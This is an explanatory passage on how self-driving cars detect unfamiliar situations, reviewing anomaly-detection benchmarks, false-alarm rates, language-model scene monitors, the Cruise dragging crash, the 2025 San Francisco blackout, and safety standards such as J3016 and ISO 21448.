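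A detection method can have a good rationale and still perform poorly. In Shoeb and colleagues' comparison on road obstacles, an ensemble had an average precision of 1.1%, against 15.7% for classifier confidence and 37.7% for a method based on rebuilding the image. The underlying network matters at least as much as the score. With a newer network pretrained on a large image collection, the highest raw score alone reached 42.7%. Training the detector on examples of strange objects, known as outlier exposure, raised the average precision of a related score from 42.7% to 81.5%.

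### Asking a language model whether the scene makes sense

All of these scores can miss a familiar object in an odd context. Tesla cars have reacted to unlit traffic lights on the back of a truck and to pictures of stop signs on billboards. Each object looked normal, and the perception system arguably identified it correctly.

In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) tried using general knowledge to catch such cases. Twice a second, an object detector turned the camera image into a written list of objects and their surroundings. A language model then reasoned about whether anything on the list might mislead the car.

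In the CARLA simulator, this language model monitor caught 92% of 50 anomalies, with false alarms in 22% of ordinary observations. A Mahalanobis detector caught only 48% at almost the same false alarm rate, 21%. With perfect descriptions of the scene, the language model monitor caught all 50 and its false alarm rate fell to 8%, so the object detector caused most of the errors. The scoring was generous, since one alert at any time while the anomaly was visible counted as a success. At two checks a second, a 22% false alarm rate would produce nearly 1,600 false alarms an hour.

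Elhafsi and colleagues then tested whether the monitor could detect the perception system's mistakes. It caught 9% of them. A language model that works from a written description can't easily detect errors in that description. SCOD, which estimates the object detector's epistemic uncertainty, caught 80% of the mistakes at a similar false alarm rate, although it had caught only 30% of the odd contexts.

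Later work has tried to make the approach faster and more realistic. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, for a quick first check. Embeddings of written descriptions responded to odd meanings but not to odd appearances, while embeddings of images caused false alarms when a scene looked new but had a normal meaning. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) moved from simulation to recordings of real driving.

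### How well detectors find strange objects

Researchers test most road anomaly detectors on two benchmarks. *Fishyscapes* (2019) has a Static set, in which objects are pasted into ordinary German street scenes, and a Lost & Found set with real hazards on the road. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) added more variety. Its anomaly track has 100 photographs with 26 types of strange object, which can be anywhere in the picture. An object counts as strange if it fits none of the 19 classes in Cityscapes, the dataset on which most of these systems train. The obstacle track has 327 photographs with 31 types of object, such as stuffed toys and tree stumps, and scores detections only on the road surface.

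These results come from a comparison in *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026). Each cell gives the average precision, then the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous pixels.

| Detector | SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | Fishyscapes, Lost & Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL (2022) | 49.1% / 40.8% | 5.0% / 12.7% | not listed |
| UNO (2024) | 96.3% / 2.0% | 93.2% / 0.2% | 74.8% / 2.7% |
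| PixOOD (2026) | 68.9% / 54.3% | 88.9% / 0.3% | 93.6% / 0.5% |
| LARAD (July 2026) | 96.6% / 2.5% | 90.6% / 0.1% | 77.8% / 11.6% |

Detectors have improved very quickly since 2022, but none is best on every benchmark. PixOOD is the best of the four on Lost & Found, but on the anomaly track, when set to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels, it also flags more than half of the ordinary ones. A company that chooses a detector based on one benchmark could easily pick the wrong one for the streets where its cars drive.

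LARAD also reaches an average precision of 98.0% and an AUROC of 99.8% on Fishyscapes Static, but these scores are less impressive than they look. Shoeb and colleagues left the dataset out of their survey because its images are made by pasting in objects, which is also how developers create examples for outlier exposure. A detector may therefore learn to recognise the pasting.

Mu and colleagues argue that most detectors respond to unusual textures rather than to objects in unusual places. A traffic cone is harmless at the roadside and a hazard in the lane, but its texture is the same in both. They therefore made images in which objects from ordinary street scenes were placed on the road, and trained their detector, LARAD, on more than 6,000 of them. This is a sensible way to teach a detector about familiar objects in unusual places, though the standard benchmarks contain few such cases.

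Scores for pixels also overstate how well a detector finds whole objects. RbA, another leading detector, had an average precision of 95.1% on the obstacle track in Shoeb and colleagues' survey. Its F1 score was only 57.4%. F1 counts objects, and is

2 × found ÷ (2 × found + false + missed)

The best F1 score in the survey was 78.4%.

The largest drop comes from scoring the whole image instead of only the road. De Martino and colleagues tested a small version of PixOOD on the original Lost and Found images. On the road surface, its average precision was 87.5%. When they included buildings, trees and sky, it fell to 0.2%, and the false alarm rate at 95% detection rose from 1.8% to 70.5%. Hazards cover only about 0.1% of the pixels, so random guessing would have done almost as well. A car could ignore alarms away from the road, but it would then have to identify the road correctly in a scene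 that its perception system may be misreading. It would also miss hazards that start off the road, such as a man on the pavement who is about to drop a wardrobe.

Speed is no longer a serious obstacle for this kind of detector. De Martino and colleagues ran PixOOD at 75 frames a second on a computer small enough to fit in a vehicle. A bigger limitation is that the benchmarks consist mostly of still pictures of objects. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) criticises them for lacking varied weather and complex scenes. The benchmarks are also almost no help in judging whether a detector would recognise a police traffic break as unusual, since every object in it is familiar.

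### Why nearly every alarm is false

Suppose a detector checks ten frames a second and has a false alarm rate of 1%. It checks 36,000 frames an hour, so it raises 360 false alarms an hour.

In the earlier illustration of the long tail, a fleet met one rare event every 10,000 miles. At an average of 25 mph, a car would meet one every 400 hours and raise 144,000 false alarms in between. If the event stayed in view for five seconds and the detector flagged all 50 frames, only about one alarm in 2,900 would be genuine. In general, if *q* is the share of frames that contain a novelty, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate,

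share of alarms that are genuine = *qd* ÷ (*qd* + (1 − *q*)*f*)

Improving *d* barely helps when *q* is this small. For half of the alarms to be genuine, *f* would have to fall to about 3.5 in a million.

If every alarm led to a call, Waymo's remote assistants would each receive more than four calls a second, with one assistant for every 43 cars.

The obvious remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row. If false alarms occurred independently, the chance of three in a row would be 0.01³, or one in a million. The car would raise a false alarm about once every 28 hours instead of 360 times an hour. Waiting for the third frame would delay the response by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels about six metres. A real novelty that stayed in view for 50 frames would almost certainly produce three alarms in a row.

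Successive frames, however, are nearly identical, so a strange billboard that sets off the alarm in one frame will probably set it off in the next. Suppose a false alarm in one frame has a 90% chance of continuing into the following one. The 360 false alarms an hour then come in about 36 runs, 29 of which last three frames or more. Combining frames therefore reduces the false alarms from 360 an hour to 29, but that is still about 800 times as many as the calculation with independent frames predicts.

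Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, point out that this correlation can extend over a whole journey. Developers train perception models on shuffled images from many trips and kinds of weather, but a car on one trip may meet only one kind of weather. If fog confuses the detector, the alarm may keep going off until the fog clears.

Detectors that process video directly could use the correlation better than a simple count does. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (Rai, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) compared video and single-frame methods on the Lost and Found dataset. At a 95% detection rate, the best video method falsely flagged 6.2% of pixels, compared with 22.8% for the best single-frame method. Three other video methods did worse than the best single-frame one, with rates from 27% to 58%, so video helps only with the right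 model. Even 6.2% is a lot of false alarms.

### Can any detector catch everything?

Better engineering may bring these rates down, but some objections concern what a detector can achieve in principle.

In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained generative models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on photographs of house numbers. The models gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than images like those they had trained on. A detector based on −log *p*(*x*) would therefore have rated the house numbers as more normal than the familiar images.

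A simple, smooth image can have a high likelihood and still be very unlike the training data. For example, if a program generates pictures by drawing 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) independently from a bell curve centred on mid-grey, the single most probable picture is plain grey, with a density about *e*¹⁵³⁶ times that of a typical result. But the program almost never produces it, because there are vastly more speckled pictures than plain ones.

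Researchers have responded by testing whether an image's likelihood is typical, not just high, and by comparing two generative models. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, doubt that these methods solve the problem. Typicality has several definitions that give different results, and which detector works well also depends on what the novel inputs look like. If ordinary values cluster around 0 and novel ones around 2, the best detector flags only high values. A detector based on likelihood would also flag −2, where novel values are even rarer than ordinary ones.

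Zhen Fang and colleagues went further in 2022 and proved that in several general settings, no learning method can guarantee a near-optimal detector against every possible novelty. Intuitively, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate accepts 99% of the inputs from ordinary driving, so it will miss any novel situation that produces inputs like those. When the traffic officer is hidden from view, for example, no detector that uses only the current image can tell the junction from an ordinary one.

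Despite the proofs, a system can learn to detect novelty under some conditions, which Fang and colleagues also described. Street scenes aren't chosen to be the worst possible input, and a detector can use more than one image. But the proofs show that no detector can be guaranteed to catch everything new, so developers have to specify which kinds of novelty it should catch and test it on those.

Li and colleagues object mainly to detectors built on classifiers. A classifier learns features that separate its own classes, and these may be of little use for separating those classes from everything else. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it was right 95% of the time. They then used the Mahalanobis distance in its features to detect dogs. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, because features that separate cats from trucks don't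 separate cats from dogs.

A classifier's confidence is also an unreliable sign of novelty. Its confidence may be low because an image contains two familiar objects and either label would fit, and it may label a new object with high confidence. Across 14 image classifiers, novelty detectors that accepted 95% of ordinary images missed more than 60% of novel ones on average.

The common remedies also have drawbacks. Disagreement between the models in an ensemble shrinks as training data grows, even if novel objects remain just as common, so this signal may become less useful to a company with hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of Li and colleagues' tests, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar things. A car trained this way might become better at flagging a carnival float but worse at recognising a cyclist in fog.

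They also tried giving a classifier an extra class for "anything else", with cups and skyscrapers as examples. The classifier then detected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. This method needs examples that resemble the future novelties, and Li and colleagues mention driving as a case where each novelty may be different.

Li and colleagues' evidence comes from classifying whole images. Road detectors have an easier task in one respect, because almost anything solid on the road is a hazard and a detector can succeed by learning what clear road looks like. This probably explains why obstacle scores are so high. Larger networks with broader pretraining also help, but even with the largest one they tested, more than 5% error remained that no detector using its features could remove. Their criticism applies most strongly to novelty with no simple physical mark, such as a suspended traffic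 rule.

### New and harmless, familiar and dangerous

A car may not need a detector that finds inputs from a different distribution, although Li and colleagues assume that a detector should do this. A billboard in a style that no training image contains is new, but the car can drive past it exactly as before. Conversely, Waymo's cars passed school buses illegally even though school buses were familiar.

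*Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, 2025), a dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, separates external anomalies, which occur in the environment, from internal ones, such as a model's failure. To find internal anomalies, Bogdoll compared two models that had learned the same task in different ways and looked for disagreements. This method doesn't need data labelled with the correct answers. On real driving data, it revealed model failures "most often in seemingly normal situations".

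This finding is easy to overinterpret because most situations are normal. Suppose 99.9% of scenes are ordinary and the rest are novel, and a model fails in 0.1% of the ordinary scenes and 20% of the novel ones. About five-sixths of its failures will happen in ordinary scenes, even though it is 200 times as likely to fail in a novel one. Novelty can therefore be a strong warning sign even if it precedes only a minority of failures. The comparison also misses any failure that both models share, and shared failures may be more common in scenes that neither model has encountered.

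A car therefore needs to detect likely failure as well as novelty, and Elhafsi and colleagues' results suggest that one monitor won't be enough. Their language model was good at spotting odd contexts but almost useless for perception errors, while SCOD had the opposite strengths. Running both would cover more failures, but the car would also have to deal with both sets of false alarms.

### Judging a novelty by its effect on the drive

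Sinha and colleagues argue that engineers should judge an unfamiliar input by its effect on the whole robot. They distinguish a shift in the distribution of inputs from functional uncertainty, which is doubt about whether a particular model will perform well on a particular input. A model may do badly on a rare input even when the distribution hasn't changed. How much the doubt matters depends on how the robot will use the model's output.

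The paper's example is a delivery drone. If its perception system misses a distant bird of an unfamiliar species, the drone will probably fly on safely, but missing a nearby tree could cause a crash. A monitor that looks only at the image might still give the bird a higher novelty score, because the tree is more familiar. A system-level monitor would also use the drone's speed, planned path and other sensors, and the time left to react.

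By this argument, a car should check whether an object it can't identify could change the right action. Suppose the software can't tell whether something on the verge is a statue or a person standing still. If the car is on the far side of a wide road, the same plan may be right in both cases. If the object is beside the lane, the car should slow down and leave more room. This check would remove many false alarms without improving the detector's ability to recognise statues. Robust imitative planning uses a related idea, in which several models evaluate the same plan.

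A serious difficulty with this approach is that the monitor needs a model of what might happen next to work out whether a novelty matters, and the novelty may make that model wrong too. A system whose model doesn't include traffic breaks could calculate that overtaking on the shoulder is safe because the shoulder is empty. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that existing monitors often rely on rules of thumb that nobody can verify under changed conditions. They call for research into monitors that can predict poor decisions before a failure occurs, but don't offer a finished method.

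Adejumo and colleagues built an early version of such a monitor for cars. A vision-language model predicts from video up to a cut-off point whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. The monitor compares this prediction with what the car did. On 235 generated clips, it detected 77% of wrong actions, with a false alarm rate of 12%. A model that judged the video in a single step detected 54%, with a false alarm rate of 7%.

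The monitor was much worse at catching missed hazards than needless reactions, a difference the average hides. In a variant with hand-marked cut-off points, it caught 65 of 70 cases where the car reacted to something harmless, such as a picture of a stop sign, but only 19 of 40 where the car failed to react to a real hazard. This variant also took a median of 47 seconds to process a clip, and most clips were five seconds long. For now, such a monitor is more useful for reviewing recorded drives than for warning a moving car.

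A faster detector would still need a threshold, and the right threshold depends on what the car does when an alarm goes off. At 29 alarms an hour, easing off the accelerator each time might only annoy the passengers, but stopping each time on a freeway would be dangerous.

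## What should a car do once it is unsure?

An unsure car can do anything from easing off the accelerator to stopping where it is. The milder responses have little downside, so a car can use them even when most alarms are false. The stronger ones protect against more dangers but also create dangers of their own.

| Response | What it gains | Risk it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | More time and a shorter braking distance | A car behind may hit it, or it may drive into the hazard anyway |
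| Keep more distance | Room for others to do something unexpected | Moving away from one object may bring it closer to another |
| Choose a plan that leaves a way out | The car can still change its mind | The way out may close |
| Ask remote assistance | Human judgement | The answer may be late or wrong, or the connection may fail |
| Hand over to a person in the car | A human driver | The person may not be ready |
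| Pull over | The car leaves the flow of traffic | The car has to move through a scene it may have misread |
| Stop in lane | No further movement | The car may block an ambulance or cause a rear-end collision |

Slowing down shortens the car's braking distance, which is *v*² ÷ 2*a*, where *v* is the speed and *a* the deceleration. With firm braking of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 23 metres to stop from 40 mph but 13 metres from 30 mph. Slowing down also gives the car more time to choose what to do, but it can still choose badly, as when a Waymo car slowed down at the flooded road and then drove in anyway.

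An unsure car does better with a plan that leaves it a way out. Suppose the software detects cones ahead but can't tell which of two lanes they close. The car can slow down and stay level with a gap in the neighbouring lane, ready to move over or carry on. This works only if other drivers leave the gap open.

A car can hand over control only if someone is in the driver's seat, and people vary widely in how long they need to take it. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and reading beforehand tended to slow them down. At 65 mph, a car travels about 55 metres in 1.9 seconds and nearly 750 metres in 25.7 seconds. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues' meta-analysis of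 129 studies, found that people respond faster when the situation is urgent and more slowly when they are holding a device. A warning time based on the average person would therefore be too short for many, and someone who has taken the wheel may still not understand the scene.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that owned the car, commissioned an outside investigation. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) pieced together a timeline from the legal and technical reports.

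The pedestrian was crossing against the signal. The Cruise car tracked her across its lane and correctly predicted that she would leave it in time, so it kept accelerating. She then stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The car's predicted paths for her and for a Nissan in that lane were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for that possibility. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did.

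The woman hit by the Nissan entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car struck her. By then, its software was tracking her only intermittently. Braking at once would have avoided her, but the car sped up slightly and sent a braking command about half a second later. It was responding to an unidentified object in its path and had not recognised that the object was a person who had just been hit.

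After running over the pedestrian, the Cruise car stopped for only a twentieth of a second. Its software had wrongly registered a side impact, so the car set off again to pull over, with her underneath. It did not register that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. One of its cameras showed her legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. The car stopped because a wheel was slipping, which the software treated as a problem with the car's own movement. It had dragged her about 6 metres and might otherwise have continued for up to 30.

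The software had therefore registered an obstacle, a collision and a slipping wheel, but not that one trapped person explained all three.

Pulling over can be sensible after a minor side impact, because a car stopped in a lane is a hazard. In this case it was dangerous because the car had misread what had happened. Koopman points out that the term "minimal risk condition" can mislead, because it means only a stable stop, which may not be the least risky option. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars, and Krisher (2023) reported that the updated software would keep them stationary in similar cases.

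In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman argues that the car could have avoided dragging the pedestrian if it had waited for remote confirmation before moving after the crash. Remote staff connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already moving. Waiting for a person is a good rule after a collision, partly because collisions seldom happen to many cars at once. It works less well for an event that affects a whole city.

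### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had prepared its cars to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. In some cases, though, a car asked a remote assistant to confirm that it should proceed, and waited for an answer.

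Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission in a filing that requests far exceeded their usual number from about 5 pm. Answers took longer, and some cars remained stopped at the junctions. The surge began around sunset, so darkness may have made unlit signals harder to identify, but Waymo blames the scale of the outage and its cars' cautious approach.

Waymo says it suspended service at about 5:55 pm, while Hoodline (2025) gives 7:21 pm. The city also disputes when the trouble started. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs its Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing in March that problems with the cars began "almost immediately", The Voice of San Francisco reported. The utility company says the outage began at 1:09 pm (Smart Cities Dive, 2025), so if Carroll is right, Waymo had several hours of warning before it suspended service.

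Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the remaining cases people had to retrieve it. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transport authority, SFCTA (2026), both report more than 1,500 stalled cars, but that figure appears to be the number of stops. The 1,593 stops also include those caused by congestion and other factors, so the total doesn't show how many cars were waiting for confirmation.

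SFCTA reports that the stalled Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

### When the whole fleet asks at once

A small remote team can normally support a large fleet because cars need help at different times. Suppose, for illustration, that 800 cars each make 0.6 requests an hour and each answer takes one minute. On average, the number of assistants needed is

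requests per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60

This gives 480 × 1 ÷ 60, or 8 assistants. If the requests are independent, more than 15 cars will need help at once less than 1% of the time, so a team of 15 is enough.

In a blackout, the requests are no longer independent. All the cars meet dark signals, and because they run the same software, they tend to be unsure about the same things. If each car now makes three requests an hour, the fleet makes 2,400 and needs 40 assistants. Fifteen assistants can answer only 900 an hour, so the backlog at first grows by 25 requests a minute.

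The backlog eventually levels off, because a car that is waiting makes no new requests. In this example, it levels off when about 500 of the 800 cars have stopped and each waits about 33 minutes for an answer. The other 300 cars then make 900 requests an hour, which is as many as the team can handle.

Confusing junctions may also take longer to assess. If each answer takes two minutes, 650 cars end up stopped. The order in which staff answer requests also matters, because an answer is of little use to a car stuck behind another that is still waiting. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, observes that some robotaxis were blocking others.

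Human drivers faced the same unlit traffic lights, and some no doubt handled the junctions badly, but each could decide what to do without waiting for an answer from the same small team.

### Waymo's changes and its critics

Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives its cars more context and reduces confirmation requests. In the example, cutting each car's requests from three an hour to one would lower the total to 800 an hour, which 15 assistants could handle. This would reduce the backlog as much as hiring 25 more people. Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. SFCTA reports that Waymo gave its hotline staff more training and began to prioritise urgent problems.

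The drawback is that cars now cross more dark junctions without a human check. Waymo introduced the checks out of caution when it had far fewer cars. Whether dropping some of them is safe depends on how often they caught a mistake, which outsiders can't determine.

Koopman told Fortune that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure, because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. Waymo's Sam Cooper said at the March hearing that the company had not immediately cancelled trips because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations. That is a good reason to finish existing trips, but not to accept new ones.

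Koopman's criticism of the management is convincing, but the software's design was also part of the problem. Waymo had designed the cars to wait for an answer, even at a junction, which relied on somebody always answering quickly.

Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to NHTSA, wants the federal government to make sure companies have backup remote staff for major failures. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Cummings and Koopman both favour extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. A size threshold makes sense because whether stopped cars cause a jam depends on how many stop in the same area.

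A second large jam followed on 4 July 2026, when dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that, according to reports, the controls that let emergency crews move the cars by hand had not worked as designed. He also asked for proof that driverless fleets can handle large incidents (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Crowds and congestion caused this jam, so better handling of dark signals would probably not have prevented it.

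### How much help is available?

The blackout and Senator Markey's inquiry have made some details of remote assistance public. About half of Waymo's assistants work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If the 70 assistants Waymo reported having on duty in February had all been free during the blackout, they would have needed about 12 minutes to answer one question from each of the 829 cars, at a minute per question. Waymo told the March hearing that it can add assistants when demand rises, but would not say when it would expand its capacity.

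Senator Edward J. Markey's office was concerned about delays in the connection between cars and remote advisers. Waymo puts its median one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 for those abroad. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no established limit for remote advice. For a car already waiting at a junction, an extra tenth of a second matters far less than several minutes in a queue for advice.

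Remote assistants can also be wrong. According to Markey's office, the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after it relied on incorrect information from an assistant. Waymo's software can reject an assistant's advice, but it did not in this case. Most assistants also can't move a stopped car, which only a US-based response team can do, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

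Several companies program their cars to pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. Smith warns that if a power cut also brought down wireless networks, Waymo's cars could receive no help. A whole fleet might then try to pull over at the same time on already jammed streets.

### Keeping a way out open while a slower model works

A language model could assess some unusual scenes without a human assistant, but it may take several seconds to answer. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha et al., 2024) presents AESOP, a system designed to keep a vehicle safe during that delay. It combines a fast anomaly check, a slower language model and a planner that keeps fallbacks available.

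1. Before the vehicle sets out, the system stores embeddings of ordinary observations. During the journey, it compares each new observation with them. The simplest novelty score is −(highest similarity to any stored observation). In the main tests, the alarm threshold was the score that 95% of ordinary observations stay below.
2. Even without an alarm, the planner calculates a normal route and at least one fallback route that ends in a safe place. The routes must all begin with the same next action, so taking that action can't rule out the fallbacks.
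3. When the alarm goes off, the language model starts to assess whether the anomaly is dangerous and which fallback would suit it. Until the answer is due, the planner allows only actions that keep all of those fallbacks possible. This usually makes the vehicle slow down.
4. When the answer arrives, the vehicle either resumes its normal route or commits to the fallback that the language model chose.

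At the threshold used in the main tests, about 5% of ordinary observations would still set off the alarm, so the vehicle might drive hesitantly for much of its journey. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the system could learn from the language model's answers, so that the same harmless anomaly doesn't set off the alarm twice.

They also proved that the vehicle will reach the chosen safe place within a fixed time. The proof assumes that a fallback exists at the start, that the language model answers before its deadline, and that the vehicle moves exactly as the planner predicts. It doesn't guarantee that the language model chooses correctly.

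In 500 simulated drone flights, AESOP, which plans for the language model's delay, reached the fallback the model chose every time. An earlier planner that kept fallbacks available but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that looked for a fallback only after detecting danger succeeded in 15%. These percentages measure whether the drone could carry out the decision, not whether the decision was right. In a separate test on written scenarios for an air taxi, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones.

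The researchers also flew a real drone. When another drone occupied its landing spot, it diverted to a second spot, and when both were occupied, it went to a holding area. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered the fast check, but the language model correctly classified it as harmless and the drone landed as planned.

For self-driving cars, the study tested only anomaly detection. In the CARLA simulator, the best version of the fast check caught 95% of anomalies with a 5% false alarm rate, but it was given perfect lists of the objects in view. These results don't show whether a car could keep its fallback options available in traffic.

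A car would have less time than the drone did and fewer safe places to go. The simulations allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, and a car at 65 mph travels 44 metres in that time. On the real drone's computer, requests to a version of GPT-3.5 in the cloud took 3.1 seconds on average, in which the car would travel 90 metres. Requests to GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds, or 550 metres. Newer models may be faster, but a cloud model still needs a network connection. Other drivers can also block a fallback, for example by stopping on the shoulder, and on a bridge without a shoulder the car may only be able to slow down or stop in its lane.

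## Do standards and laws count recognising the unexpected as part of driving?

J3016, SAE International's standard defining the levels of automation, lists a system failure and an exit from the ODD as the two grounds for starting a fallback. A carnival float parked in the right-hand lane is neither, so whether a car has to recognise that the float is strange depends on what the standard, and the laws that use similar terms, count as driving.

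### What J3016 includes in driving

J3016 calls driving the "dynamic driving task" and divides it into six subtasks: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and using lights, horn and signals to make the vehicle noticeable. Deciding where and when to travel is not part of the task. Monitoring the surroundings means detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events, and preparing a response to them.

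Noticing a hazard is therefore part of driving, and the definition makes no exception for hazards that are new to the software. It also covers people who suspend the normal rules. In one of the standard's examples, a police officer announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign. The announcement is another condition for the car to sense, and it does not make the officer the car's driver.

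Fallback is a separate function from driving, and a system that can drive can't necessarily perform it. A newer SAE International standard for measuring driving performance, *Dynamic Driving Task Assessment (DA) Metrics for Automated Driving Systems* (2025), leaves fallback out of its scope.

To qualify as level 3 or 4, a system must recognise the edge of its ODD. This doesn't apply to level 5, which has no ODD limits. A level 3 system has to determine whether it is about to exceed its limits and, if so, ask the person in good time to take over. A level 4 system has to start its own fallback.

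J3016 doesn't name unfamiliarity inside the ODD as something a car must recognise, but three passages come close. At levels 3 to 5, the system monitors its own performance of the whole driving task, which means evaluating whether it is driving appropriately. A discussion near the end extends the detection of events to "undiagnosed driving automation system errors". The definition of remote assistance covers a car that meets a situation "it cannot manage". In the example given, a level 4 car comes to unannounced roadworks within its ODD, alerts a person that it can't get round them, and receives a new path.

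The roadworks example assumes that the car can detect when it is stuck. One could argue from this that recognising novelty is already an implied part of driving, and the passage on self-monitoring supports that argument. But a system could monitor its own performance just by checking that it is following its planned path and keeping clear of obstacles. A car overtaking police vehicles on an empty shoulder might pass both checks. J3016 gives no test to distinguish a car that is driving well from one that has misinterpreted the scene.

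The standard is also only a classification and imposes no requirements. A car's level reflects what its manufacturer designed it to do, so a level 4 car that drives into a flood is still level 4. The April 2021 edition remains current. ISO, the international standards body, publishes a technically equivalent text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), and has marked it for revision, which could close the gap.

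### Hazards the developers haven't thought of

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with cars that behave dangerously even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed while the software misreads its images. The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether the car would behave hazardously in them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
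| Known to the developers | Keep it that way | Change the design or restrict its use, then test |
| Unknown to the developers | No direct action | Search for such scenarios, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable |

"Known" here means known to the developers, which can differ from what the model has learned. Engineers may understand floods well even though the driving model's training data includes hardly any, and the model may cope with a carnival float that nobody at the company has ever imagined.

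Developers search for unknown hazards by driving long distances, varying scenarios at random in simulation and analysing where the design is likely to fail. Showing that the remaining risk is acceptable is harder. Suppose hazardous surprises arrive at random at a rate *r* per mile. The chance of meeting none in *n* miles is

*e*^(−*rn*)

A company can be 95% confident that the rate of hazardous surprises is below *r* per mile after driving about 3/*r* miles without one, because at a rate of *r* the chance of driving that far without one is about 5%. If the target is one hazardous surprise per 100 million miles, the company needs about 300 million miles without one. At four million miles a week, that takes almost a year and a half.

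New software complicates the count of miles, because it can create hazards that couldn't have appeared in earlier driving. For example, Waymo's cars began to drive past stopped school buses after a routine release. Strictly, the company would have to restart the count with each version, so in practice it has to argue that most of the old evidence still applies.

ISO 21448 requires the developer to search for unexpected situations, and to keep searching after release by monitoring cars in the field. A developer could in principle meet this requirement with a car that cannot recognise novelty, provided the search was thorough and the remaining risk was low.

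UL 4600, an American standard written mainly by Koopman, covers what happens after deployment in more detail. It requires a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. The company must also attach measurable indicators to the claims in its safety case and monitor them while the vehicle is in service. If an indicator crosses its threshold, a claim or an assumption behind it is probably false, and the company has to revise the argument or the car.

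Suppose a company claims that its cars stay out of closed lanes, with a threshold of one entry per 10 million miles. If Waymo's cars drove four million miles a week, their 11 closed-lane incidents in 40 days would amount to about one every two million miles, nearly five times the threshold rate. None of those incidents hurt anyone, so a count of injuries would not have included them.

Such an indicator counts only recorded surprises, so it misses a scene that a car misreads if nobody reports the error. UL 4600 therefore gives companies a reason to build cars that record their own uncertainty, even when they detect it too late to change what they do.

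### Comparing the car with a good driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses the question indirectly, by requiring that a vehicle be able to drive itself safely and legally. When judging whether a vehicle meets this requirement, the government must consider a statement of safety principles. These principles must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a stricter comparison than the average driver in Waymo's crash figures.

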